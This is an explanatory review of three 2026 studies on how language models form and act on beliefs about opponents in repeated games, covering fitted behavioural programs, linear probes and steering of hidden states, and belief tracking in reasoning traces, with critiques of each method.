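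Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, fitted programs to games of repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and a player got 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, which prevents opponents from exploiting a player but also keeps that player from exploiting them.

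The opponents were 15 bots, and a player could beat any of them by detecting its pattern. Seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as cycling through rock, paper and scissors in that order, or copying the other player's last move. The remaining eight counted patterns in the other player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted.

The human data came from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul (2024), in which 411 people made about 129,000 choices. Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same bots: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games against each bot and saw the complete history before every move.

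The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, probably because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People who kept playing reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the history grew longer. No player did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots.

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict these choices. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score. The first program gave each move the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed changes based on earlier programs and their scores. Each program had up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate, which an optimiser fitted to the data. The system scored programs on how well they predicted moves in games that the optimiser had not used, and on how simple their code was.

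Wang and colleagues compared the resulting programs with three alternatives on a separate set of games. The programs predicted all five kinds of player better than the Nash equilibrium did. They also beat an extended version of a standard behavioural game theory model that combines reinforcement with beliefs about the opponent. A neural network trained on the same data predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the programs did, but it was worse at predicting the other three models.

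### What the programs contain

For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best one. All five programs have two main parts. One estimates each move's value from payoffs, much like Q-learning, and the other keeps statistics on the opponent's moves.

| Player | Learned values depend on | Statistics about the opponent | Also updates moves it did not play |
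|---|---|---|---|
| People | Both players' previous moves | How often it plays each move | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | The move only | How often it plays each move | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Both players' previous moves | Which move follows its last move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | Both players' previous moves | Which move follows its last two moves | Yes |

The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro stores a probability for each move the opponent might make after rock, after paper and after scissors. These all start at one third. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the opponent follows rock with paper three times. Each time, the probability of paper after rock moves a fifth of the way towards 1, so it rises to 0.47, then 0.57, then 0.66.

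The next time the opponent plays rock, the program multiplies its forecast by the payoffs, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.8 points for scissors, 0.3 for paper and −0.1 for rock. It combines these with the learned values and a few habits, such as repeating its own last move, and then makes a logit choice.

The 0.66 is a belief about the opponent's next move, and the program uses it to compare expected payoffs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro works in a similar way, it acts on beliefs, at least in this game. But the beliefs are simple, and Wang and colleagues classify all five programs as level 1 because none of them accounts for the possibility that the opponent may also be forecasting. This fits the models' limited success against the bots that predict the other player, since even the strongest models did only slightly better than random play against the hardest two.

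The program for people is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe it, like the others, as forecasting the opponent's move and best-responding. But its code uses the opponent's move frequencies to weight each learned value, whereas the Gemini program multiplies its forecast by the payoffs.

### Why the best-fitting program may not be the real one

A player can exploit a pattern in an opponent's moves without predicting the next move. Suppose a bot usually plays paper after it plays rock. A player who has learned only that scissors usually wins the round after the bot plays rock will beat it as reliably as one who predicts paper.

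The difference is even harder to see when the player also updates the values of moves it didn't make. As with multiplicative weights, a player that updates the values of all moves at the same rate chooses like one that forecasts from the opponent's past moves, although its table of values contains no forecast.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose. To check them, they gave the programs the real history of each game, one round at a time, and the predicted moves would have won about as often as the real ones. Because each prediction started from the real history, errors could not build up as they would in a complete game. In another test, they multiplied all payoffs by ten, and the score of the Gemini 2.5 Flash program fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Predicting each move with equal probability scores 0.33.

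Programs with different structures can also fit almost equally well. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 keep different statistics about the opponent, but each predicted the moves of the other models in this group well. A model's moves are therefore weak evidence about which statistics it tracks, if any.

The search may have favoured programs with opponent models. Among the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most included an opponent model and nearly all included value learning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of these programs, and it was told to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and draw on the scientific literature, so it may have been inclined to propose familiar ideas. The prompt for the players also told them to consider the opponent's strategy, which could have led the language models to make forecasts they would not otherwise have made.

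The comparison with people is also flawed because each language-model program describes a single model, while the human program uses one set of numbers for everyone. An average over people who think in different ways could look simpler than any one person's thinking. Wang and colleagues accept that expert players may have more sophisticated models of their opponents.

### How a linear probe works

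Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the mechanisms in their programs exist inside the models. When a language model processes a prompt, each layer turns every word or part of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests whether hidden states contain information about other players.

The experiments used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained a payoff table with two actions per player, along with up to 30 rounds of history, and the model answered with only the letter of its next action. The opponent played action A with a fixed probability that was not included in the prompt. The models also played a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player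 doesn't know the secret word and the others try to identify that player from one-word clues.

A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers know the opponent's true strategy in every game, so they can adjust the probe's weights, without changing the language model, until the probe predicts that strategy as well as possible. For the simplest experiment, they collected 4,000 games, used 80% of them to train the probe and choose its settings, and tested it on the rest.

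Sobotka and colleagues read the hidden state at the last position in the prompt, because any information that affects the model's next word must be there. The probability that a probe produces is a decoded belief. They obtained the corresponding stated belief by adding a question about the opponent to the end of the same prompt.

Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's strategy, the game's Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and, in The Chameleon, the identity of the chameleon. The models' stated equilibria were less accurate than the same average answer given for every game. Decoded beliefs were not more accurate for the fifth fact, the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for the word, so they compared the hidden state with the model's representations of the possible words.

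The comparison favours the probe in that the probe learns from thousands of games labelled with the correct answers, while the model answers without any examples. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this training rather than from better information in the hidden state.

### What the probe might be inferring itself

A probe could also compute the answer itself from past moves that the model had only stored. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the history and payoffs in Llama's prompts, without using the model. This formula did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or identifying which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did much better on both, so the model must have done some of the computation.

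For the opponent's strategy, however, the formula did nearly as well as the probe. This is unsurprising, because counting how often the opponent has played A is enough to estimate its probability. The hidden states may contain little more than a tally of moves for this target. The main results on payoffs use the same target.

Other checks support the finding that the information is present. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, showed the same drop in accuracy on harder problems as the linear probe. Decoded beliefs also remained more accurate in most cases when the researchers relabelled the actions, described the game as a chief executive's decision, or used models not trained to follow instructions.

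Probe accuracy fell when identifying the opponent's type required more steps. When the prompt gave a separate strategy for each of two types, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was no better, and sometimes close to chance, when the model had to derive the two strategies from the types' payoffs.

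### Updating over many rounds

When the prompt states both types' strategies, Bayes' theorem determines how much each move should change the odds between them. In the earlier example, Bob played *a* with probability 0.9 if he was the first type and 0.3 if he was the second, so each *a* should triple the odds of the first type and each *b* should divide them by seven. A researcher can check these changes without knowing the model's initial odds.

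Sobotka and colleagues compared the actual changes with the correct ones on a logarithmic scale. Early in a game, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. If a change were half the correct size on this scale, an *a* would multiply the odds by about 1.7 instead of 3. The correlation between the actual and correct changes also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

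Some of this drift could come from the probe, which might be less reliable when the correct probability is close to 0 or 1. But stated beliefs, which don't involve a probe, also drifted. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two closed models that reason before answering, drifted too, but more slowly.

The hidden states also represent some moves more clearly than others. In round 15, the probe learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's hidden states much faster than its middle moves. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, every round is equally informative, so a coherent player would weight them equally.

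### Steering the decoded belief

A probe shows that the model contains information, but not that the model uses it to choose an action. Suppose Ann writes down every move Bob makes but always chooses by the maxmin rule. A probe could recover Bob's move frequencies from her notes, and best-responding to them might raise her payoff. But changing the notes would not change her choice, because the maxmin rule doesn't use them.

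Steering tests this by changing the information while the model is choosing. Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state, which pushed the decoded belief towards a different opponent strategy. They then compared the model's action probabilities with its probabilities when the history really came from an opponent playing that strategy.

In the two-action games, steering moved the model's play closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It had no reliable effect in The Chameleon, where the researchers lacked a trained probe, or for gpt-oss in poker.

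The 70% is evidence that the models use the decoded information to some extent. A change that only made action A more likely should not have produced this result, because the target's direction depends on each game's payoffs. But Sobotka and colleagues compared steering only with the 50% expected by chance. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested random changes of the same size and found that these had less effect.

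A weak effect has at least two explanations. The model may encode the belief but convert it poorly into an action, or it may choose using a broader representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a gap between belief and action. They argue that in either case the model fails to use accurate information that its later layers can read directly.

Their definition of a belief does not require the model to use the information. Under a stricter definition, a player has a belief only if it uses the information as its forecast. A model that stores a tally but never turns it into a forecast would then have failed to form a belief rather than acted against one. The lost payoff would be the same, but training the model to act on its forecasts would not help if it had none.

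### How much payoff the information could add

Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 two-action games by best-responding to their decoded beliefs. Best-responding would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so even a small probability on the worse action counted as a loss. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that the models usually preferred the worse action. Llama's play closed 34.4% of the gap between the payoff from random play and the highest possible payoff. With two actions, this corresponds to an average probability of about 67% on the better action, with more weight on games with more at stake. The researchers report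 that their conclusion also holds when they assume the model always takes its most likely action.

The result is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it might seem, because Sobotka and colleagues drew every payoff at random. In about half of all such games, one of the model's actions is dominant, so it is the best response to any belief. Their example prompt is one of these games. Action B gives the model 9.6 points against A and 7.9 against B, while A gives it 4.2 and 4.4. B would therefore be the best response even if the decoded belief were wildly inaccurate, and choosing A would be a mistake that no belief could explain.

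A sharper test would use only games in which the best action depends on the opponent's strategy. It would also compare the decoded belief with a simple count of the opponent's past moves. If acting on either earned about the same payoff, the result would mainly show that the models make poor use of the history in the prompt.

The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer closed model, although researchers could test only its stated beliefs. In two-action games, the model would have received a higher payoff in 8.5% of trials by best-responding to those beliefs. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%.

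### A preference for the letter A

Part of the lost payoff comes from a bias toward the action labelled A that is unrelated to the opponent. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, Llama gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely between games.

Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt to test whether Llama was biased towards the first option. Llama still favoured A, so the bias was towards the letter. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little bias towards either letter.

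Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the preference for A and changed the models' play considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Like Ann's rule of tossing a coin, a preference for a letter can produce a wrong move whatever the player expects the opponent to do. Someone who compared only beliefs and payoffs would count that move as a failure to act on a belief.

The preference could also distort another result. Probes were least able to identify the opponent's type when the two types differed in their payoffs, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in that condition, more often than in the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may respond directly to the history and the payoffs without representing the type.

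However, the setup implies that each type plays a mixed equilibrium strategy, which would make both of the model's actions best responses. The 94% would then depend on how the researchers treated ties. If they counted A as the best response whenever the two actions tied, a model that preferred A would score well without reasoning about the opponent.

### Following a belief through written reasoning

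The models in the probing experiments answered with only an action. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each. In each round, mutual cooperation gave both players 3 points, mutual defection gave both 1, and if only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Before each move, the model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds.

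Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which of five strategies the opponent was using and one about what the model would do. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. One of the five, the grim strategy, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

| Opponent | Identified correctly before reasoning | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of best action before reasoning | Probability of best action after reasoning |
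|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing among five strategies, but gave the best action a probability of 87%. A random opponent does not react to what the model does, so defecting is always better, earning an average of 3 points per round compared with 1.5 for cooperating. Following a rule of defecting when in doubt would therefore earn as much here as best-responding to a correct belief.

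The result for the grim strategy is less impressive than it looks. Once the model has defected, permanent defection is the best response, so the model scores well for continuing to defect. The score in those later rounds does not reflect the payoff lost when the first defection ended mutual cooperation.

Correct identification matters more against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the best response. The model usually cooperated when it recognised this opponent and usually defected otherwise. On average, the probability of the best action fell from 71% to 35% with reasoning. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer, it had favoured the right one earlier in its reasoning.

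Some of these errors were hard to avoid. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as a player who always defects, or a grim player whose opponent has already defected. If the model's prior gave these three equal probability, each would still have a probability of one third after ten such rounds.

The model could still test the opponent by cooperating once, then defecting in the next round and seeing whether the opponent copies the cooperation. Given the prompt's 70% chance that the game continues after each round, the test loses 1 point if the opponent always defects, but gains about 3.6 points on average if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the model then returns to cooperation. The test therefore raises the model's expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 22%. Becoming certain too early stops the model from gathering the evidence that could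 correct it.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that changes in the model's answer about the opponent predicted later changes in its choice of action better than the reverse. This is consistent with the model forming a belief and then acting on it, but the order of events does not prove causation. The researchers got more direct evidence that the written text matters by deleting individual sentences. When they deleted one that summarised the opponent's past moves, the model's predictions for later sentences about the opponent changed.

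Finally, they used a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write later. In one round against tit-for-tat, words about exploitation appeared in the estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote "exploit". In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in the estimates but never in the written reasoning.

These words are poor evidence that the model had recognised an opponent who punishes defection. They appeared slightly more often against the random opponent than against tit-for-tat, and were common even against the opponent that always cooperated. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not change the hidden states, so they could not test whether the unspoken concepts affected the model's choices. They also studied only one fairly small model and only opponents with fixed strategies.

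### Combining the two methods

Sobotka and colleagues leave open where the link between information and action breaks down. They could still decode the opponent's strategy and type in the late layers, where the model forms its choice, so the model does not seem to lose the information before then. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. One would expect this order if the model used the type to choose its action, but it is only a correlation.

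Researchers could use a fitted program to predict what they should find inside a model and how strongly changing it should affect the model's play. Of the four language models in the rock-paper-scissors study, only GPT OSS 120B has public weights. Its program keeps a running frequency for each of the opponent's moves. If the model does the same, a probe should be able to find these frequencies. Raising the frequency for rock should make the model more likely to play paper, by about as much as the program predicts. If the researchers then changed the payoffs so that scissors beat rock, the same intervention should make scissors more likely. A model that still became more likely to play paper would be following a learned association between the two moves rather than best-responding to a belief.
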